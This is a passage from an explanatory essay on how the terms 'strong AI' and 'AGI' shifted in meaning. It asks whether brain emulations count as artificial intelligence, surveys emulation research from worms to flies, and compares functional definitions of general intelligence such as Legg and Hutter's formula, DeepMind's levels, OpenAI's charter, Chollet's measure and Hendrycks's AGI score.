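The last of these is the most serious, and Goertzel's own explanations of it show how far the original meaning had blurred, since neither quite matches Searle's 1980 thesis. In writing, Goertzel describes Searle's hypothesis as the claim that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. In his interview with AI Podcast, he describes strong AI as the hypothesis that digital computers could have true consciousness. The first resembles Searle's 1982 version, in which passing the Turing test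 proves that a machine has mental states. The second is much weaker than what Searle attacked, since a computer might be conscious for reasons that have nothing to do with its program.

One advantage of "AGI" was its link to the *g factor*, or general intelligence, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Goertzel never much liked the name. "Artificial" suggested to him that the machines would only ever be tools. No real system is completely general, and he says that, outside some abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. He kept the term because people with a technical background understood it immediately.

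### Did people mishear "strong"?

A popular explanation for the change in the meaning of "strong AI" is that it began as a misunderstanding. In a short talk, *Against Strong AI*, Tim Tyler suggests that outsiders overheard experts discussing the strong and weak AI hypotheses but didn't understand much of what they heard. They noticed that supporters of machine intelligence said "strong" and sceptics said "weak", and took the words to describe how powerful the machines were rather than how much each hypothesis claimed. The mistake was plausible enough to catch on, and the new meaning eventually became more common than Searle's.

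Tyler offers no examples to support the conjecture that "strong" moved from describing a hypothesis to describing machines, but the conjecture is right. Goertzel's complaints give it some support, because only someone who took "weak" to describe machines would worry about insulting Deep Blue's programmers. Kurzweil's contrast between "strong" and "narrow" is better evidence. A chess program can be narrow, but it would be strange to call a hypothesis narrow in the same sense, so Kurzweil was clearly talking about machines.

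The dated texts fit less well with his account of how this happened. If the misunderstanding came first, we would expect the human-level meaning to appear only after people had begun to apply "strong" to machines. But Copeland used the word for an aim in 2000, and Crabbe and colleagues used it in 2001 for a "bold claim" about reaching the human level. Both uses involved human-level ability without treating "strong" as a word for powerful machines.

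These writers also knew the field. Copeland had examined Searle's argument in detail, Crabbe and his co-authors were writing the standard introduction for one of the main AI discussion groups, and Kurzweil had followed the field for decades. They may have picked up a usage that began with other people's confusion, but a simpler explanation doesn't require anyone to have misunderstood the term. A machine with a mind like ours would presumably be able to do what we do, and abilities are easier to describe than a mind. Writers who wanted a short description of strong AI therefore mentioned the abilities, and later readers remembered those.

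These explanations could both be partly true, and a handful of texts from 2000 to 2005 aren't enough to show how much each contributed. Earlier examples would help. If magazine articles from the 1980s called powerful computers "strong AI" without mentioning minds, that would favour Tyler's explanation. Definitions from the same period that conflated minds with abilities would favour the gradual explanation.

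Tyler also misdescribes where the phrase started. Searle's main argument against strong AI in 1980 was the Chinese room, which he thought showed it to be false. Tyler instead has Searle arguing that people should prefer the weak hypothesis because it is more cautious, since no experiment could confirm what the strong one adds. Tyler's definition of weak AI, that machines only act as if they think, is also closer to Russell and Norvig's than to Searle's. "Eclipsed" is too strong, because lecturers were still teaching the mind meaning in 2023.

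### "Strong AI" in reference works today

Reference works now define "strong AI" differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the meaning that concerns minds, in which weak AI is the view that machines do or will act intelligently, and strong AI adds that these actions can be real intelligence. In March 2026, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gave "strong AI" as another name for AGI, alongside "full AI" and "human-level AI".

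Wikipedia's *Weak artificial intelligence*, as it stood in February 2024, was more candid. It described strong AI as "defined variously" and gave four definitions:

- a machine that can apply intelligence to any problem
- a machine about as intelligent as an average person
- a machine vastly more intelligent than an average person
- a machine with consciousness, sentience and a mind, which the article gives as Searle's sense.

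These definitions can't all describe the same thing. A machine that matched an average person at every task but had no conscious experiences would meet the second definition and fail the third and fourth. Whether it met the first would depend on whether an average person can apply intelligence to any problem.

The meaning of weak AI has also changed. The Open University's *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle's definition and then describes weak AI as "an intensely practical, engineering discipline" that aims at recognisable but limited intelligent behaviour. This is close to what most people now call narrow AI. For Searle, a psychologist's computer model of human memory would be a clear example of weak AI, even though it might have no practical use.

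According to Wikipedia's article on weak AI, the cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto argues that the weak AI hypothesis has nothing to do with the difference between general and narrow AI, and that researchers don't commit themselves to strong AI by basing a system on human cognition. A team might copy some feature of human memory because it works well, or to test a theory about that feature, and still doubt that the program remembers the way people do.

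The term "AGI" has become ambiguous too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI left out consciousness, and Goertzel decided against the term "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about minds.

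## Does a machine copied from a brain count as artificial intelligence?

If strong AI just means a machine with human-level abilities, a working copy of a human brain seems to qualify, since it could do whatever the original could. But some people feel a copied brain isn't *artificial* intelligence, because nobody invented its intelligence.

In the LessWrong forum thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, one commenter claimed that a person conceived by artificial insemination is "technically a Strong AI". The commenter was arguing that human-level AI might not be able to make itself smarter, because this person has human-level intelligence but can't look at her own neurons, work out what they are doing and fix them.

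Another commenter replied that a new way of bringing egg and sperm together doesn't make the result artificial. This commenter wanted to reserve "AI" for thinking machines whose design differs significantly from any natural one. They still counted "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for emulated people, because engineers would have to understand quite a lot about a brain to move it onto different hardware. They would count an organic brain only if it reused nothing more advanced than the visual cortex, so growing a copy of the human neocortex from DNA would just be building a natural intelligence.

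Both positions have problems. A doctor's help makes the conception artificial, but not the child's intelligence, just as planting a tree by hand doesn't make the tree artificial. The second commenter stated a rule about design but applied a different one. An emulation has as little original design as possible, because its builders try to change nothing. It differs from a brain grown from DNA in its material, and perhaps in how much its builders have to understand.

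### Four tests of "artificial"

The two commenters were relying on at least four different tests:

- *Purpose.* Did somebody make it on purpose?
- *Originality.* Is its design something other than a copy of nature's?
- *Understanding.* Do its makers understand how it works?
- *Material.* Is it made of something non-biological?

The table applies them to five cases. The brain-inspired chip has circuits that imitate neurons and their spikes, but engineers choose how to connect the circuits. The neural tissue is a cluster of living neurons grown in a dish.

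| Case | Made on purpose? | Not copied from nature? | Understood by its makers? | Non-biological? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Brain-inspired chip system | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Lab-grown neural tissue | Yes | No | Very little | No |
| Artificially conceived child | Yes | No | Very little | No |

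Everything in the table passes the purpose test, and so does any planned child conceived in the usual way. Purpose may be necessary for something to be artificial, but it isn't enough.

A test that counts a machine as AI only if its builders understand how it works is too strict. Engineers know how they trained a language model and what arithmetic it performs, but they can't explain most of what its billions of weights do. The builders of a brain emulation would similarly know how single neurons behave but not how the neurons together produce a thought. People still call language models AI, so its builders' lack of understanding can't disqualify an emulation.

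The two remaining tests, originality and material, both classify the language model as artificial and the tissue and the child as not artificial. They give different results for the emulation, because its design is copied but its material is unnatural. They would also give different results for an organic brain that engineers had designed from scratch, with living cells arranged in a way found in no animal.

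Some writers build one of these tests into their definition of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (2009), the computer scientist Henry Thompson says the goal of AI is to create non-biological artefacts that behave intelligently. This definition includes emulations but excludes every organic brain, however original its design.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy looks instead at how the thing came about. Turing wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner" from the machines he was discussing. The encyclopedia also excludes people who began in a test tube or developed outside a womb, and says AI has to be "made, not grown". This settles the cases of the child and the tissue but is less helpful with an emulation, because engineers make the software, while the structure it reproduces grew in somebody's head.

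In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) thought that what mattered was whether a machine's makers had designed and specified it as a computational structure, not what it was made of. If IBM wired and programmed an intelligent robot, that would probably be AI, but if the chemical company DuPont brewed and moulded an android from synthetic organic matter, that probably would not. Had DuPont designed and specified its android as a computational structure, however, the material would not matter, and electronics would simply be the easiest way to build it.

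An emulation meets half of this condition. Its builders must specify it as a computation to run it on a computer, but they don't design that computation. Haugeland also had in mind a theory of intelligence that resembles the explanation of a sophisticated program, and a list of 86 billion neurons and their connections falls well short of that.

### Real diamonds and fake ones

"Artificial" can mean either "fake" or "made by people", and some of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. In a 1985 book, Haugeland illustrated the difference with diamonds. A *simulated* diamond, such as cubic zirconia, looks like a diamond but isn't made of carbon. A *synthetic* diamond is real diamond made in a laboratory. He suggested the name "synthetic intelligence" for machine intelligence that is both man-made and genuine.

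Whether an emulation would be more like the synthetic diamond or the cubic zirconia depends on one's theory of the mind. A functionalist would consider its intelligence synthetic, while Searle would consider it only simulated.

The comparison assumes that real intelligence, like real diamond, depends on what a thing is made of or how it is organised. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we don't treat everything this way. A chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, because the real wine has to come from the right vineyard, whereas any vodka is real vodka whoever made it. Intelligence seems much more like vodka, since we can tell that a stranger is intelligent by watching her solve a hard problem, without knowing where she was born.

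Diamonds also show that a copy of something natural can still be artificial in the sense of man-made. A laboratory diamond has the same carbon lattice as a mined one, but a jeweller still has to tell customers which they are buying. Likewise, an emulation could have exactly the same organisation as a natural brain and still be man-made.

*Synthetic Intelligence*, on the personal blog taylor.town, applies the comparison to "test-tube babies", who are real babies. That is right, but it answers a different question from the one on LessWrong, where nobody doubted that the child was really intelligent.

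### Does building an intelligence require understanding ours?

In the 1960s, copying a brain and designing an AI seemed more closely related than they do now, because people expected AI designers to need a lot of knowledge about brains. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than itself. Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that people would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both" to design the first one.

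Good based the paper partly on a talk he gave at a biocommunications conference in October 1962, and much of it is about neurons. In a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, groups of neurons that become active together, called cell assemblies, embody memories and ideas. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, to explain recall and meaning. He thought that an ultraintelligent machine would also need some physical representation of meaning. Although he expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, he thought the machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", performing a huge number of operations at once.

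Good was right about parallel hardware, which engineers now use to train and run all the leading models. His claim about understanding looks weaker, because language models have become so capable without their designers first understanding human thought. These models don't strictly refute him, since they don't yet far surpass people at everything, and his "or both" means the claim could be met in more than one way. But they make it much harder to believe that designers must understand human thought first.

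Thompson described a stronger view. He had noticed that people at a conference used "artificial intelligence" and "cognitive science" inconsistently, so he proposed that AI is about machines and cognitive science is about people. Either field could succeed without the other. Deep Blue, for example, plays chess by methods so unlike a grandmaster's that we learn nothing from it about how grandmasters play. Thompson then invented the *strong CogSci hypothesis* as a counterpart to the strong AI hypothesis. It states that reconstructing human intelligence is the only way to get intelligent behaviour from a non-biological artefact. The *weak* version allows for artefacts whose intelligence is distinctly non-human.

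If the strong CogSci hypothesis were true, the originality test would be useless, because every possible AI would be a copy of human intelligence. But if playing chess is intelligent behaviour, Deep Blue shows that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about general intelligence. A supporter could say that language models have partly reconstructed human intelligence from the enormous amount of human writing they learned from. That seems to use "reconstructed" too loosely, since the models' makers didn't set out to reproduce human thought processes and don't know how far the models use them.

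Reconstructing human intelligence also needn't involve neurons. Thompson himself objected when someone suggested starting from the brain. Like the supporters of strong AI whom Searle described, he compared the mind to a program. A Lisp program means the same thing whatever runs it, and he argued that a good account of thinking likewise doesn't involve the properties of neurons. If he is right, emulating a brain reproduces a vast amount of irrelevant detail. But until someone knows which details matter, copying all of them might be the safest way to include the ones that do.

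The main attraction of emulation is that it might work without a theory of thought. In the LessWrong thread, one person argued that evolution's designs are so tangled that we could copy a human brain but never understand it. Someone else answered that scientists could run the copy and experiment on it, as they have with muscles and honeybees. A more pessimistic blog post in The New Atlantis points out that Newton would not necessarily have found his laws by making a perfect simulation of a falling apple. An accurate copy would not be an explanation of how the brain works. But researchers could pause it, rerun the same moment a thousand times and change a single neuron each time, none of which they can do with a living brain.

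### Why emulation is a separate route

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues took their distinction between simulation and emulation from it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

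By these definitions, emulating a brain is a different project from designing an AI, even if both produce a machine that can hold a job. Designers can use any method that works, so a shortcut that makes the system faster or more accurate is progress. The same shortcut would spoil an emulation, because the result would no longer work the way the brain does. For example, an emulation that was better at mental arithmetic than the person it was copied from would be a less accurate copy.

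The projects also depend on different advances. Designers of AI mostly need computing power, training data and better algorithms. People building brain emulations need computing power too, but also better ways to scan brains and record their activity. A recent LessWrong essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, therefore estimates emulation's timeline separately from AGI's. It divides the work into scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model, which it calls "functionalization".

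### How far emulation has come

No one has faithfully emulated any animal's whole brain. The table shows the state of emulation work on the five animals that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in September 2025, updated with a fly map from 2026.

| Organism | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | About 300 | The whole nervous system, several times | Crawling and simple reactions, in a simulated body |
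| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing unfinished | Control of eye position; swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; over 166,000 with the nerve cord | The whole central nervous system | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
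| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex | No human behaviour; only very large networks of simplified neurons |

The worm is the most sobering case. Researchers published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, in 1986 after 15 years of work, and four decades later nobody can accurately simulate one on a computer. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* sensibly proposes that a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real one would, and that its behaviour should not become less realistic over time. The best models fall well short of this. BAAIWorm, from 2024, crawls in a realistic zigzag and combines some sensory information. OpenWorm can move but can't yet learn or steer by smell and temperature.

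Part of the problem is that wiring alone doesn't determine what neurons do. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A connectome probably isn't enough to reproduce a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, if it isn't enough for the worm's 300.

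Still, a connectome alone can predict a surprising amount about a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues built the model behind much of the recent excitement:

1. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Each one adds up its inputs and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold.
2. They set the strength of each connection to *c × n*. Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, counted as negative if they inhibit, and *c* is the same number for the whole brain.
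3. They adjusted *c* by trial and error.

In the model, a connection with 20 synapses is exactly twice as strong as one with 10, which is unlikely to be true of a real fly. Even so, when researchers switched on its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports 95 percent accuracy at predicting the simulated fly's "motor behavior". But the 2024 model had no body, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately a simulated fly moved. The sentence Futurism quotes from the scientific paper is about which neurons respond.

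Eon Systems' simulated fly, which rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl, uses a brain model based on this work. In September 2026, scientists published a map of a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so mapping it makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

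Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault, a neuroscientist, was delighted but insisted that nobody had uploaded a fly. The *Beat Saber* player had trained on one piece of music, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a separate trained program handled most of the task, so the connectome was irrelevant. He says getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem.

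Most progress on larger brains has been in mapping. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. Recording neural activity is further behind. By late 2025 nobody had recorded every spike from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain at once, so modellers must often guess how the neurons they have mapped behave.

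Claims about a simulation's scale can hide the fact that it doesn't work like a brain. In 2009 an IBM team announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation. The New Atlantis objected that the team could have simulated more neurons by simplifying them further, and that calling the result "human-scale" would have been just as meaningless. Researchers have since run networks approaching the size of a human brain, which shows that the hardware is nearly big enough, but they don't have the data to make such a network work like anyone's brain.

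### Should emulations count as strong AI?

Common usage doesn't settle the question, because people disagree about what to call even the fly models. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) calls networks based on the male fly's connectome "fruit fly brain AI". The Decoder describes Eon as copying brains "rather than building AI", and one of Eon's founders calls emulation the "counterpart" of artificial intelligence.

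The simplest argument for counting human emulations as strong AI is that the term now usually refers to abilities. An emulated adult would have the full range of human abilities, and under a definition based on ability, it doesn't matter where they came from. An employer who could rent either an emulated accountant or an equally good one designed from scratch would care about the price and the quality of the work. The emulation would also be software, so its owners could copy, pause or edit it.

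Emulations are especially hard to exclude from the definition of AI because they can be edited. Suppose engineers give an emulated person a better memory, then a new way of planning, and continue until almost none of the original wiring is left. The result is surely an AI. Anyone who denies that the original emulation was an AI has to say that it became one along the way. That could happen without any single edit being decisive, just as no single lost hair makes a person bald, but it suggests that emulations differ from other AI only in degree.

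The argument for excluding brain emulations is that engineers only move a person's existing intelligence to a computer and don't create it. Suppose a woman is scanned after her death, and the emulation remembers her wedding and still hates coriander. If her family accept that it is her, they will say that she is running on a computer and will hardly call her an artificial intelligence.

The engineers would also have done something different from what most AI researchers are trying to do. Copying a brain doesn't show that someone can design an intelligence, just as photocopying a novel doesn't show that they can write one. Treating copied and designed intelligence as one category makes forecasts worse, because a cheaper way to trace neurons brings emulation closer but is almost no evidence about when designed AI will reach the human level. It could also mislead people about safety, since a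 copied person might have very different motives from a designed system.

These are good reasons to have separate names for emulations and designed AI, but they don't show that emulations aren't AI. A photocopy of a novel is still man-made, even though photocopying didn't create the plot. The family's reaction is harder to dismiss, but seems to be mostly about respect. People resist the word "artificial" because it sounds like "fake", but a patient with an artificial heart has a real pulse, and someone can likewise have a genuine mind that runs on an artificial system.

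A rule that fits all these cases is that an intelligence is artificial if somebody made it on purpose and its design, material or manufacture is unnatural. Language models are unnatural in all three ways. An emulation has a natural design but an unnatural material. A brain assembled in a factory from ordinary molecules would count because of its manufacture, as a laboratory diamond does. The artificially conceived child doesn't count, because after conception she grows like anyone else. Lab-grown tissue doesn't count either, though it would become a borderline case if engineers arranged the cells to their own design.

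By this rule, a faithful emulation of an ordinary adult's brain would be strong AI in the capability sense, while one of a fruit fly's brain would be AI but far from strong.

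## Which definitions of general intelligence look only at what a system does?

Under a purely functional definition of general intelligence, an emulated accountant and an equally good designed one count as equally intelligent. Some other well-known definitions depend partly on how a system acquired its abilities, or on which abilities it uses to do a job.

### Universal intelligence

The most abstract functional definition is a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common, settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that phrase mathematically. (Legg had already suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.)

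In Legg and Hutter's framework, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is how the coins landed, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

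An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.
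- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
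- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The formula doesn't refer to anything inside the agent. Legg and Hutter think an agent's inner workings matter only if they affect its performance, and they reply to Searle that the same is true of understanding.

### Why a specialist can beat a generalist

To see the effect of the weights, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

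| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **0.2125** |

The specialist wins, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. Even perfect scores in both harder environments would raise the generalist's total only to about 0.228, which is still too low to win. With equal weights, the generalist would have won, with an average of 0.73 against 0.33.

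The formula penalises specialists whose speciality is complicated, but an agent whose speciality is simple enough can score well without being general at all. It therefore doesn't measure breadth in the ordinary sense of how many different things an agent can do. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which scores very low because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

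The example exaggerates the problem by having only one environment at each level of complexity. Long programs vastly outnumber short ones, so complex environments together have more weight than the table suggests. Still, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the real formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems, and that complexity is not the same as difficulty.

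Legg and Hutter chose these weights partly because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight, so they had to favour some. They favoured simple ones because they think intelligent reasoners prefer simple explanations. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Agents that prefer simple explanations will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

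They also knew that a complex environment can be easy. If every action earned the maximum reward, an agent could do nothing and still get a perfect score. They still weighted environments by complexity, because the preference for simplicity applies to explanations of an environment, however hard it is to succeed in. This is a good reason to give simple environments some extra weight, but a much weaker reason to halve the weight with every added bit of complexity.

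The ranking can also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. Suppose that in another language the first environment took 4 bits to describe and the second took 2. The specialist's total would fall to 0.0625 and the generalist's would rise to 0.25, so the generalist would rank higher, although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking can change and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

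The formula also can't be used to evaluate real agents directly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a test, just as mathematicians define a random sequence without being able to check one for every possible pattern. They suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it in a large sample of randomly generated environments, with a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) followed this approach.

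Universal intelligence also doesn't define a human-level score. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do. They suspect the score might not be very high, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our senses. The formula could in theory rank every possible machine, but nobody could use it to determine whether AGI had arrived.

### Levels of AGI

Definitions that compare machines with people do include a human level. Legg also worked with Morris and colleagues on Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. Their first principle is to judge a system by its capabilities, not by the processes that produce them. They allow that later definitions may also consider processes, if researchers get better at working out what happens inside neural networks.

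Several of their other principles narrow down which capabilities matter:

- The tasks are cognitive. Physical skills make a system more general, but an AGI doesn't need them.
- *Metacognitive* abilities are essential. These include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.
- The system only has to be able to do the tasks. It doesn't have to be doing them in the real world, where laws or ethical worries might keep it out of a job it could do perfectly well.
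- The tasks should be ones that people value, even if they are hard to score automatically.

A rating depends on the level a system reaches at *most* tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the ChatGPT of 2023 only "Emerging AGI", although they judged the leading language models "Competent" at writing short essays and simple code. A "Competent AGI" could still be very bad at a few tasks that everyone finds easy.

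The grid is less precise than it looks, because Morris and colleagues don't supply the list of tasks. They call their own placements approximate and say a definite classification would need a standard set of tests. The grid is mainly a way to compare other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI", at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, fits many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's own. OpenAI's definition fits better two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI", which starts at the 99th percentile.

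### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is functional because it covers any system that can do the work, however it does it. The system must also be "highly autonomous", so one that wrote excellent contracts but needed a lawyer to check every clause would not qualify. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets the definition as meaning that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

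This definition is attractive mainly because economists already measure work. But "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and these could give different answers if the machines were better at well-paid work. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably didn't intend to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

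They also object that some intelligent activities have no clear economic value. Emotional intelligence is an example, though it may show up in the economy indirectly by helping someone become a successful chief executive. And they worry that a definition based on economic value implies that people must actually put the system to work. That seems a little unfair to the charter, which can easily be read to mean that the system *could* outperform people.

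A more serious problem is that which work is valuable depends on the economy. In a country where nearly everyone farmed, machines that could only farm might meet the definition. The standard can also become harder to meet, because when machines make a kind of work very cheap, people spend more of their time on whatever machines can't do, and this may become most of the valuable work. To serve as a fixed target, the definition therefore needs a date, as in "most of the work that people were paid for in 2018".

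OpenAI has not always used the same wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but didn't define AGI.

### Chollet and the cost of learning

Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one learned it in 20 games and the other needed 20 million. If we look only at how well they play now, they are equal. François Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the first program is more intelligent. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of three things:

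- *Priors*, which are whatever knowledge the system starts with.
- *Experience*, which is how much practice or data it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, which is how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

Chollet's reason is that developers can make even a system that learns very badly very good at any particular task, such as chess, by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. Its high skill then shows how much knowledge and data they supplied, not how intelligent it is.

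This definition is functional, since it is about what a system can learn to do and doesn't require any particular mechanism. But to apply it, people need to know what the system's makers built in and what it trained on, as well as how it performs.

To control for prior learning, Chollet devised puzzles that require very little knowledge. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games instead. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games isolate abstract reasoning and test how well a player copes with novelty and ambiguity, plans ahead and adapts.

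Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their argument is convincing for brain size and computing power, but less so for experience. If the rat had learned algebra from a single lesson and the person had needed a year, many of us would think the rat was cleverer. Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for this, since an agent that learns slowly usually misses rewards while it learns. But it doesn't count what happened before the test, which is what Chollet cares about most.

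The better approach depends on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to give a system a particular job needs to know how well it does that job, regardless of how it learned. But if the job keeps changing, how quickly the system learns may matter more than its present skill.

### A human test battery for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from *psychometrics*, the measurement of mental abilities. Psychologists developed this theory by analysing which test scores tend to go together in people. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrower ones, such as working out a rule from examples.

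To produce an "AGI score", the method goes as follows:

1. Divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent.
2. Divide each of these into narrower abilities, worth a few percent each.
3. Give the system tasks adapted from human tests, and award credit for each narrow ability it has.
4. Add up the points. A total of 100 percent means AGI.

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to name the letter missing from "do_r". Another is to say whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside have gone mouldy. Others are to list as many uses of a pencil as possible, or to recall what happened at the end of a draft novel that the user shared the day before.

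Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
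| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project still gave scores only for these two models, and there seem to be no published scores for any 2026 model. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if developers equipped it to work as an agent, but doubts that it would reach 100 percent.

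GPT-5's total doesn't mean that it could do 57 percent of what people do, or that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI in time or effort. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 percent on speed would get nine points even if it could remember nothing new from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets strong abilities hide weak ones. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero.

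Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this point. They say that a system that scored 90 percent in total but had no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. The objection also doesn't affect their threshold, because a system can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks on everything.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is also mixed, but for a different reason from Chollet's. Its tests measure behaviour, but its list of abilities comes from a theory of how human intelligence is organised. They also want to know whether a system has those abilities or only works around the lack of them. For example, they think that looking facts up online may hide a model's poor memory, whereas a purely functional definition would give the model credit for finding the answer.

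### Which tasks should count?

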